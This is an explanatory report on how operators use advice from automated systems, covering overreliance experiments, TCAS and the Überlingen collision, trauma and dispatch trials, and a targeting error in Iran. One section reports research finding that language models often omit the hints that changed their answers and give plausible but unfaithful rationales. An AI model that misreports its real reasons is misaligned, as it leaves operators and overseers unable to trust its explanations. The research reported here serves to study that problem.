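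Showing the AI's confidence worked well partly because it helped people see which reviews to check. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight errors, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Its error rate was 28 per cent on those 25 and 4 per cent on the rest.

The explanations were less helpful for checking the AI's recommendations. Of the people judging reviews who mentioned using the explanations, about 30 per cent said the highlights helped them read faster, which means that some were reading less of the evidence.

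Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw its route as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

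In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In mazes of 50 by 50, which are much harder to solve by eye, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. The same route written as a list of moves ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace every move themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, which suggests that they were choosing how much effort to put in.

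In the clearest version, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the three wrong exits each was shown, but with only 45 chances for error, the true error rate could still be about 6 per cent. A bigger problem is that software able to detect the wall could reject the route instead of recommending it. The ordinary highlighted line is a fairer test, but the maze was on the screen, so people could see every error, which isn't true in the field. If the crew's floor plan is out of date, a highlighted route to the bedroom will look unbroken even if somebody has since bricked up the doorway.

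The two sets of results are compatible. Highlighted words in a review show what the AI responded to, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. With a highlighted route, the reader only has to check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a route. A reason helps an operator to the extent that it makes checking the recommendation quicker than working out the answer alone.

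### Operators of uncrewed vehicles

Military researchers usually discuss reasons as part of agent transparency. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory defined this as how well an interface lets an operator understand a software agent's intentions, reasoning and expectations. The three levels of their model cover what the agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. These correspond to Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

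Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested the middle level with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested new routes for a convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles. The operator accepted or rejected each suggestion while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. RoboLeader was right 66 per cent of the time. One group saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information.

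In the first experiment, 60 people knew about possible hazards on the current route but nothing about the alternative. Giving the reason reduced complacency. Adding the time brought complacency back, and the operators chose worse routes and judged less accurately how far to trust the agent. In the second experiment, operators also had information about the alternative route. The reason then made little difference to complacency, perhaps because they could already compare the routes. With the time added, operators again performed worse, and they also decided faster.

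Wright and colleagues had expected extra information to lengthen decisions, so they treated shorter times as a sign of less thought. A good reason can also shorten a decision, so speed alone would not show this, but performance fell as well. They attribute the harm to ambiguity. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) also link greater effort to more complacent behaviour, which fits the maze results.

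This is a problem for anyone who wants to show provenance, since provenance includes a date. But if the display gives only a time, the operator has to work out whether the fog will have cleared by now. RoboLeader also gave the time it received the information, which may be much later than when somebody saw the fog. A display could instead calculate the report's age and show what it implies, such as "fog report 50 minutes old, probably out of date". Wright and colleagues did not test such a display, so their results are evidence against showing unexplained times more than against showing provenance.

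Joseph Mercado and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Their agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission, and every participant worked at three levels of transparency. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response times did not. Having two plans to compare may have made the reasons more useful, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

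Later work has included professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. This tests whether navigators understand what such a system shows them, but not whether they would reject a bad manoeuvre, which matters more for an advisory system.

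### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

A language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it describes what led to the answer. They can test this by changing something in the question and, if the answer changes as a result, checking whether the rationale mentions what was changed.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what changed their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and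 detail are not signs of honesty. In the burning building, the equivalent would be a paragraph about heat and air supplies when a sentence in the log had determined the recommendation.

The reasons a model gives can also be unfaithful when nobody plants a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Some models answered yes to both questions or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

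More encouragingly, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without working through it in writing. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a quick judgement or a bias. All these results concern reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If an advisory system asks the model for a justification after it has chosen, the justification cannot have influenced the choice. The models tested are also more than a year old and differed widely, so a service would have to test the one it uses.

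Even an unfaithful rationale can help if it mentions a fact the operator can check, and faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the system's argument is good. But an operator who relies on the rationale to predict when the system will fail needs it to be faithful. The reversing condition is better for this purpose because it comes from rerunning the calculation without the window report, so it correctly describes what the advice depends on even if the calculation is wrong.

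Written rationales also take time to produce. In the test by Dantas and colleagues, a few lines of justification nearly tripled the assistant's answering time. Their system also stores the title and page number of each passage it retrieves, so an analyst can read the original in the manual. The analyst still has to judge whether the model interpreted it correctly. Dantas and colleagues plan to add automatic checks that answers do not depart from the retrieved text.

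### A paragraph or a line

Suppose a language model gives the crew leader this rationale:

> Thermal imaging shows a person in the far bedroom, and a separate report of movement at the window confirms it. The corridor is still passable, and the crew has enough air to search and return to the stairs. Conditions are worsening, but the high probability of finding an occupant outweighs the present risk to the crew, so the crew should search now.

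The paragraph takes about 25 seconds to hear. The error is in the words "separate" and "confirms", and nothing in the paragraph prompts the leader to question them. The alternative is to follow the advice to search with one line, "Withdraw if the second report is not independent", which takes about three seconds and directs the leader to the doubtful fact. A real device should use plainer words, such as "Withdraw if the window report came from your own radio call". The leader may remember making that call, or can ask the dispatcher who saw the movement.

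A rough calculation shows how long such a check can take and still be worthwhile. Suppose there is an even chance that the log entry repeats the leader's message. Without a check, the leader follows the advice and searches. If the entry is a repeat, withdrawing instead would lower the expected loss from 70.9 to 66.7, a difference of 4.2. A check that settles the question would therefore lower the expected loss by half of that, or 2.1, before counting the delay. Suppose also that each second of delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability that the crew dies, which carries a loss of 300. Each second then adds 0.3 to the expected loss, so the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than seven seconds. A short question over the radio might fit into that time, but the paragraph would take too long, even if all of it were true.

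The line also has a weakness, because it focuses the operator's attention on one fact and would not show that the software had left out the ladder.

An operator can check a reason in seconds if it names a fact that the operator can see, remember or ask about, and if that fact is enough to decide what to do. Examples are a blocked staircase, a low air gauge, and the cloud that the Air Force's planning software did not account for. A battle manager who read "infrared weapon, assumes clear sky" could have quickly compared it with the forecast.

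Other recommendations come with no reason the operator can check. The leader cannot check a 0.13 probability of flashover by looking down the corridor, and a pilot cannot confirm in two seconds that climbing is safer than descending. Only earlier testing can justify trust in such advice. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, so it takes 300 cases without an error to support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent. The claim covers only situations like those tested. The software can still show the operator the limits of its testing, for example with the message "flashover estimate not tested in buildings with timber floors". A leader who knows what the floor is made of can then decide how much weight to give the estimate.

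## Measured results in cockpits, trauma rooms and emergency call centres

Few advisory systems have measured results from outside the laboratory. TCAS, the collision warning system used on airliners, has the most complete record. Two randomised trials have also measured how computer advice affects trauma teams and emergency dispatchers at work.

### How TCAS issues an instruction

An aircraft's TCAS unit sends radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their identity and altitude. From the replies, the unit works out each aircraft's distance, direction and closing speed. As the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the unit then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Engineers call this time tau, and in its simplest form it is the distance divided by the closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on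 may close at 900 knots, which puts them 8.75 nautical miles apart when tau is 35 seconds. At a closing speed of 300 knots, they would be less than three nautical miles apart at the same tau. A warning triggered at a fixed distance would therefore come too late at the higher speed or too early at the lower one.

Above 20,000 feet, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" when tau, the estimated time to closest approach, falls below 48 seconds. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre, because the display is imprecise and the other crew would not know what the pilots were doing. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The pilots should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without asking the controller first. At that speed, the aircraft moves about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, or about 500 feet if the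 crew takes ten seconds longer to respond.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices over a data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. If both choose the same direction simultaneously, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. Most encounters don't need this coordination. Only one aircraft receives an advisory in 80 per cent of cases, and both do in 16 per cent, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. If the first advisory isn't working, TCAS can increase the required climb or descent rate to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction.

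### Risk reduction and pilot compliance

*Airborne collision avoidance system* gives an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision in Europe by a factor of about five. This figure must rest largely on modelling, because collisions are too rare to compare directly and no airline would fly without TCAS to provide a control group. Katz (2025) charts the worldwide collision rate since 1970, but radar, procedures and traffic also changed over that period, so the chart cannot isolate the effect of TCAS.

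The benefit also depends on pilots, who often respond incorrectly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings to check what aircraft in core European airspace did after an advisory. According to FlightGlobal's report on the EUROCONTROL analysis, only 38 per cent of first advisories had a correct response after eight seconds. Nearly 24 per cent had no adequate response, and in 33 per cent the aircraft was moving the opposite way. For climb and descend instructions, correct responses never exceeded 30 per cent. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin.

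Pilots report following more advisories than the radar analysis found. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, whose answers suggest that crews did not follow 15 per cent of advisories and flew opposite to 6 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because a pilot who responded late or climbed too gently may remember following the advice, while the radar analysis counts the response as incorrect. The survey also depends on memory and on who chose to answer. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is about one advisory in seven not followed.

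The radar figures are hard to reconcile with a fivefold reduction in risk. If a correct response removes 90 per cent of the collision risk and any other response removes none, crews would have to respond correctly 89 per cent of the time to cut the risk by a factor of five. At 38 per cent, the risk would fall by only about a third. Either late and gentle responses still provide much of the benefit, or pilots respond better when a collision is close, or the fivefold estimate is too optimistic. EUROCONTROL concedes that its radar study is not well suited to showing whether safety suffered.

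In the survey, a pilot had seen the other aircraft in 45 per cent of the cases where the crew did not follow an advisory. Seeing the other aircraft can be a good reason not to follow one, and US rules allow this if the pilot can be sure of staying clear. But EUROCONTROL warns that people misjudge the position and movement of aircraft they can see, and the other crew may be about to manoeuvre.

Training appears to help. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots who face unannounced advisories in simulator sessions tend to respond better in flight. Airlines that run these surprise drills may also train their pilots better in other ways, so the drills may not explain the whole difference. About 5 per cent of the pilots who had been involved in an advisory that wasn't followed reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

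Airbus offers a system that links TCAS to the flight director and autopilot to address slow and weak pilot responses. With the autopilot on, the aircraft flies the manoeuvre unless the crew intervenes, but this also shifts TCAS from advising the crew towards acting itself.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for the area, moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A German controller saw the danger on his screen and tried to call him, but could not get through.

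| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

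One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They continued to descend. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. He was dealing with a third aircraft when the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending. The Tupolev and the Boeing collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

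The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, though more slowly than its designers had assumed. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) shows that they switched off the autopilot after about two seconds and were descending at 1,500 feet per minute 12 seconds later. When they followed the instruction to descend faster, the vertical gap between the aircraft shrank because the Tupolev was descending too. Coordinated advice can therefore harm a crew that follows it if the other crew doesn't.

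The Tupolev's crew had reason to think they should follow the controller over TCAS. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could mean that the controller took priority. International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an FAA circular with clear instructions to follow TCAS. Each crew did what its airline had taught, so warning pilots to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

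The version of TCAS in both aircraft could reverse its advice only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing never met this condition because they descended almost together.

A similar event had already happened in Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before TCAS told it to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended, while a DC-10 also descended on the advice of its own TCAS. The two aircraft carried 677 people, and their crews avoided a collision by sight at the last moment. Japan's investigators sent their recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after the accident at Überlingen.

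ICAO then strengthened its rules, effective November 2003, to stress that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre against it. The BFU argued that TCAS should have priority because a pilot at that point has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does. This is persuasive for a conflict 35 seconds away at night, although it assumes that the transponders are sending correct data.

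The software took longer to change. Version 7.1, published in 2008, detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending while less than 100 feet apart, and can reverse its advice. EUROCONTROL counted eight other such cases in European airspace in the five years after the collision. Some pilots had responded to the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster, so the new version replaced it with "level off, level off". Europe has required version 7.1 on large aircraft since December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

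### The state of ACAS X

ACAS X, which takes its advice from a table of scores computed before the flight, is now an approved alternative to TCAS. ICAO's standards have covered ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, since November 2022. The European Union (2025) changed its rules to let turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms, or with more than 19 passenger seats, carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. Approval for operations in Europe followed in March 2025.

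ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* states that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision, but the evidence comes from safety simulations. TCAS has by far the longer operational record, and at least 25,000 aircraft carry it. Like TCAS, ACAS Xa depends on pilots responding correctly, so better advice will not help a crew that manoeuvres in the opposite direction.

### Prompts in the trauma room

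A trauma team has many more actions to choose from than a pilot avoiding another aircraft. Within a few minutes, it may need to clear the airway, give blood, order a scan and examine the patient's back. The review *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* reports that up to 8 per cent of trauma deaths may be preventable, and that one study found only 53 per cent compliance with protocols, even in established centres.

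*Trauma Resuscitation Errors and Computer-Assisted Decision Support* (2011) reports the main randomised trial of computer prompts in trauma care, which Mark Fitzgerald and colleagues ran at a Melbourne trauma centre between 2006 and 2008. During the first 30 minutes of treatment, a computer displayed prompts based on the hospital's treatment algorithms. Reviewers used video to count each team's departures from those algorithms.

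| Group | Patients | Errors per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before the randomised phase | 300 | 2.53 |
| Randomised to no prompts | 436 | 2.30 |
| Randomised to prompts | 435 | 2.13 |

Between the two randomised groups, prompts reduced errors by 0.17 per patient, or about one error for every six patients. The 7 per cent reduction was statistically significant (P = 0.04) but small. Comparing the prompted group with earlier patients more than doubles the apparent benefit, but other changes at the hospital could have caused part of that difference. About 22 per cent of resuscitations with prompts had no errors, compared with 16 per cent in the earlier group.

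The trial also reported less blood use, fewer cases of pneumonia from inhaled material, and fewer complications from managing shock. It did not report fewer deaths. The differences are an encouraging sign that the prompts helped patients, but some were only just statistically significant, and the researchers tested several outcomes.

The main measure is also flawed, because reviewers counted departures from the algorithms that the computer prompted staff to follow as errors. A team that sensibly ignored a bad prompt would have scored worse. The staff also knew when they had prompts, and all the patients were at one hospital. The trial is good evidence that prompts make a team follow a protocol more closely, and weaker evidence that this helps patients.

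Protocols also address only some errors. *Breaking the silence* examined 189 trauma cases and found 130 potential errors, of which 29 involved communication and 12 were departures from established algorithms. A prompt to give a drug doesn't help if the person who has to give it doesn't hear the order. The hospital had selected the 189 cases for review, so the proportions may not apply to ordinary care.

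A more recent system shows how advice on a screen can fail to reach the team. Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, tested TraumaFlow in 30 real cases at a German trauma centre. A junior doctor entered information on a tablet, and the software recommended actions from the national guideline. An observer recorded 74 recommendations that either influenced the treatment or conflicted with it, excluding advice the team was already carrying out.

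The team acted on 37 per cent of the 74 recommendations, most often by placing a second intravenous line or checking the patient's tetanus protection. It neither carried out nor discussed 47 per cent. The observer judged the other 16 per cent inappropriate, including eight recommendations to immobilise the neck of a patient with no sign of a neck injury. The team therefore acted on about 44 per cent of the appropriate recommendations.

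The most common omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. Teams did not give it in ten cases where there was a possible reason to use it. This may be serious under-reliance on the system, though the drug was not necessarily needed in those cases. Some senior doctors may have decided against it without saying so, and others may never have heard the recommendation. The counts don't separate these causes, which need different remedies.

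Records made with TraumaFlow had 20.5 of 25 items complete, compared with 18.4 on paper, but the system made no measurable difference to workload. Bruckelt and colleagues found that 37 per cent of its recommendations led to actions the team might otherwise have missed. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not randomise the cases and the observer who judged the advice was the study's first author. The team might have taken some of those actions without the tablet, such as placing the second line a minute later. The study also did not test whether patients recovered better.

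### Alerts in the emergency call centre

A dispatcher can tell a caller to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, but only after recognising that the patient's heart has stopped. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that dispatchers miss up to 25 per cent of cardiac arrests during the first call.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Calls entered the trial once this probability passed a threshold. The dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert in half of these calls, while in the other half the software recorded the alert but did not show it.

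Over the 16 months of the trial, the software detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent. But showing the alert made little difference:

| Confirmed cardiac arrests in the trial | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
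| Dispatcher started instructions for compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result mainly to dispatchers not complying with the alerts and suggest more training. The figures point to several other causes.

The trial had little room to show an improvement. It included only calls in which the software had detected a possible cardiac arrest, and these were mostly easy for dispatchers too. Dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5 per cent of the arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had chosen the trial's size to detect a gain of ten. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. The trial therefore can't rule out that the alert helped dispatchers catch most of the arrests they would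 have missed.

Most alerts were also false. In the group that saw them, 2,122 of 2,581 (82 per cent) did not correspond to a confirmed arrest. People may learn to discount a signal that is usually wrong, as in the alarm experiments by Bliss and colleagues.

The alerts were even less reliable when the dispatcher had not suspected an arrest, and only about 3 per cent of those alerts were correct. Across both groups, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the software had detected, and they gave less than a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 of the false alerts. If they had obeyed every alert, they would have sent about 28 needless full responses for each additional arrest they recognised.

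That may still be worthwhile, because early compressions can save a life and the needless responses would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7 per cent, from 56,449 to 57,968. By Horvitz's rule for interruptions, obeying the system is worthwhile if missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as a needless response. A service with spare ambulances could reasonably accept this, but one with none might delay help for somebody else. Someone in charge has to make that judgement, because leaving it to each dispatcher during a call is unfair.

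*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the alert software also did not explain its predictions to dispatchers. Displaying the caller's words "he's making a snoring noise" would have given the dispatcher a reason to ask about breathing, since gasping after a cardiac arrest can sound like snoring. Nobody has shown that this would have changed the trial's result. An alert could also recommend the next question instead of a diagnosis.

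Timing may have mattered too. The software produced its alert about 20 seconds before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest. But dispatchers who saw the alert still took 20 seconds after it to recognise the arrest, compared with 22 seconds for those who did not see it. Those who saw it may have been confirming it with the caller, or following their usual questions without paying it much attention.

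The software's sensitivity of 85.0 per cent, compared with the dispatchers' 77.5 per cent, overstates its practical advantage, because downtime meant it processed only about 75 per cent of the centre's calls. If the downtime affected all calls equally, the software detected about 64 per cent of all the centre's cardiac arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did. The downtime doesn't explain the trial's result, because calls received during it could not enter the trial.

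### Battlefield triage and firefighting

Medics in battle face the same problems as a trauma team, with fewer people and worse equipment. They may also have to decide which of several casualties to treat first, and experienced medics can disagree about this. DARPA announced its In the Moment programme in 2022 to study such decisions. Its researchers measure how trusted experts make difficult choices, adjust an algorithm to decide similarly, and test whether people would delegate decisions to it. The evaluators don't know whether a person or an algorithm made the decisions they are judging.

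In 2024 Brian Hu and colleagues published work from this programme that tested language models in 62 triage scenarios. They tried to align the models with different attributes of decision-makers, such as fairness and risk aversion. This makes the values behind a recommendation explicit, which is an advantage over a hidden default. But willingness to delegate only measures trust, and written scenarios cannot show whether more casualties would survive.

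Other aids have simpler tasks. The US Army's APPRAISE-HRI software, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2024, uses vital signs to sort casualties into three levels of bleeding risk. It is a status display, because the medic still decides how to respond. Clearance allows the Army to use the software but is not evidence that medics make better decisions with it.

Into Tomorrow's *AI tool for wounded troops* (December 2026) announced an AI tool for treating wounded soldiers when no medic is available, but gave no results. A soldier without medical training could gain more from such a tool than a medic would. For example, if an untrained soldier would choose the right treatment 40 per cent of the time, the tool 70 per cent and a medic 85 per cent, then always following the tool would help the soldier but make the medic's choices worse. But the soldier is also less able to notice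 bad advice or describe a wound to the tool accurately. A useful trial would compare soldiers given the tool with soldiers given a printed first-aid card, since the card might provide most of the benefit.

Firefighting has well-known prototypes but much less evidence about how they affect decisions. In 2016 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated AUDREY, an assistant meant to combine firefighters' sensor data and send each of them recommendations. A demonstration of this kind can show that messages reach crews, but not whether crews make better choices as a result.

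Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and their partners worked on a narrower task, predicting flashover. Their 2022 model, FlashNet, used temperatures from a building's heat detectors to predict it up to 30 seconds ahead, with about 92 per cent accuracy. They trained and tested it on more than 41,000 simulated fires in 17 home layouts. A real house may have an open window or a missing wall that no simulation included. Thirty seconds is about as long as TCAS gives a pilot, but a crew at the far end of a corridor may need longer to reach the stairs.

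### Why the results differ

| | TCAS | Trauma prompts | Cardiac-arrest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions to choose from | A few vertical manoeuvres | Dozens, some of them at the same time | Full response or not |
| Sensing | Replies from transponders | Monitors and what staff enter | Software's transcript of the call |
| Feedback to the operator | Flight data show the response, but rarely whether a collision was likely | The patient's condition, which has many causes | A later diagnosis, if someone links it to the call |
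| Training with the system | Simulator sessions of varying realism | Instruction by video (TraumaFlow) | A protocol for responding to alerts |
| Authority | Overrides the controller | Team decides | Dispatcher may ignore it |

A short list of actions makes advice easy to give and follow, but it isn't enough to improve decisions. The cardiac-arrest alert offered even fewer choices than TCAS and produced no clear gain. A bigger difference between the two systems is how much their advice adds to what the operator already knows. A pilot at night usually can't tell which way the other aircraft will go, and TCAS can coordinate with that aircraft directly. The cardiac-arrest alert had less to add, because Copenhagen's dispatchers had already recognised nine in ten of the arrests in the trial.

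TCAS can have so much authority partly because it has better sensing than the trauma and dispatch software. The trauma software relied partly on what a busy doctor entered, and the dispatchers' software had only a frightened caller's description. But TCAS's advice still depends on what it can detect. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. The jet's transponder had stopped working, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect it.

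Users get poor feedback in all three settings, for different reasons. A crew that ignores a TCAS advisory will nearly always land safely, because most advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. The pilots may conclude that ignoring it was a good decision. *TCAS RA Survey* recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to tell crews how they responded, which at least corrects errors of technique. The Copenhagen call centre could have told dispatchers which of their alerts later proved right, to help them learn when to take one seriously. Doctors had little chance to learn from experience with TraumaFlow, since 10 of the 18 used it only once.

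Requiring pilots to follow TCAS makes sense because hesitation is dangerous, the two aircraft have to coordinate, and the pilot seldom has better information. Requiring trauma teams to follow TraumaFlow would have put neck collars on eight patients who showed no sign of needing one. In the burning building, the closest equivalent to TCAS is the air gauge, which measures one thing and leads to one action. A fire service could reasonably require crews to follow its air-reserve rule in most cases, but a recommendation to search the bedroom rests on much weaker evidence, so the service has no comparable grounds for requiring the leader to obey it.

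## Errors that reached real operations

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US planners had selected the site with the help of the Maven Smart System, and their records still listed it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military.

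The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the investigation and may have reasons to stress some causes over others. They described a series of small mistakes, most of which belong to a particular stage between sensing and decision.

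### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to train software to find people and vehicles in drone video and other images. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google left the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement in targeting, and that the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines the different feeds in one display.

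Maven now fuses more than 150 data inputs, and its users can follow an operation from choosing targets to directing forces. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon used it in the Iran campaign to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, adds that tools such as Anthropic's Claude searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Maven therefore fuses data, helps generate and rank options, and displays the results, while people approve the strikes. Most of the people who used it to plan the campaign worked in a headquarters, where they could consult specialists and lawyers.

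### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard base. Bloomberg's September account and its earlier one, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), give this history:

| Date | At the site | In US intelligence systems |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | The site remains listed as a Guard facility |
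| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No correction |
| 2019 | The school operates openly | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the targeting database |
| After 2019 | The school stays open | Staff review the building several more times without correcting the database |
| February 2026 | Children are at school when the missiles hit | The site enters Maven with its old classification |

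The 2019 analyst had done the difficult part by noticing the change. But the official targeting database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to update it by hand. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have historically not been connected to it, and a more automated replacement is years behind schedule. The information that would have saved the school was in the US intelligence system but never reached the fusion step. Anyone who later reviewed the building could have corrected the entry.

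Correcting every old record would have taken too long in the last days before the war. When US intelligence agencies began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year. Checking only the first day's targets would have been far quicker. If a tenth of 1,000 targets had old images, and an analyst needed 20 minutes to compare each image with a recent one, the work would have taken 33 hours, or a little over three hours for ten analysts. In Minab, commercial satellite images already showed the walls and the playground.

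Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though officials told Bloomberg it was unclear why. If Maven had no such function, these staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or system had checked the record, which is a form of automation bias.

A CNN report from July differs from this account. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since they may concern different programs or people, but they call for different remedies. A planner who wrongly expects a warning needs software that gives one, or a clear statement that it won't.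 If officials ignored warnings, adding more would achieve little unless the software also blocked strikes based on old records until somebody looked at a new image.

Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for reasons to rule the target out. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many errors it misses or how often it flags a sound record.

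### The people who reviewed the target

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. In US practice, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have all taken part. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high from one stage to the next.

Several reviewers give little protection if they all rely on the same record. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong entry, only one wrong entry in 32 will get past all of them. But if half of all wrong entries contain nothing suspicious, and the reviewers look at nothing else, at least half of the wrong entries will get through however many reviewers there are.

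The reviewers also had little time. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. Planners could have used the time saved to check the records, but the order to strike so many places at once left them less time to finalise each target. The New Indian Express reports that they assessed the targets within days. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The real figure depends on the number of teams, which is not public.

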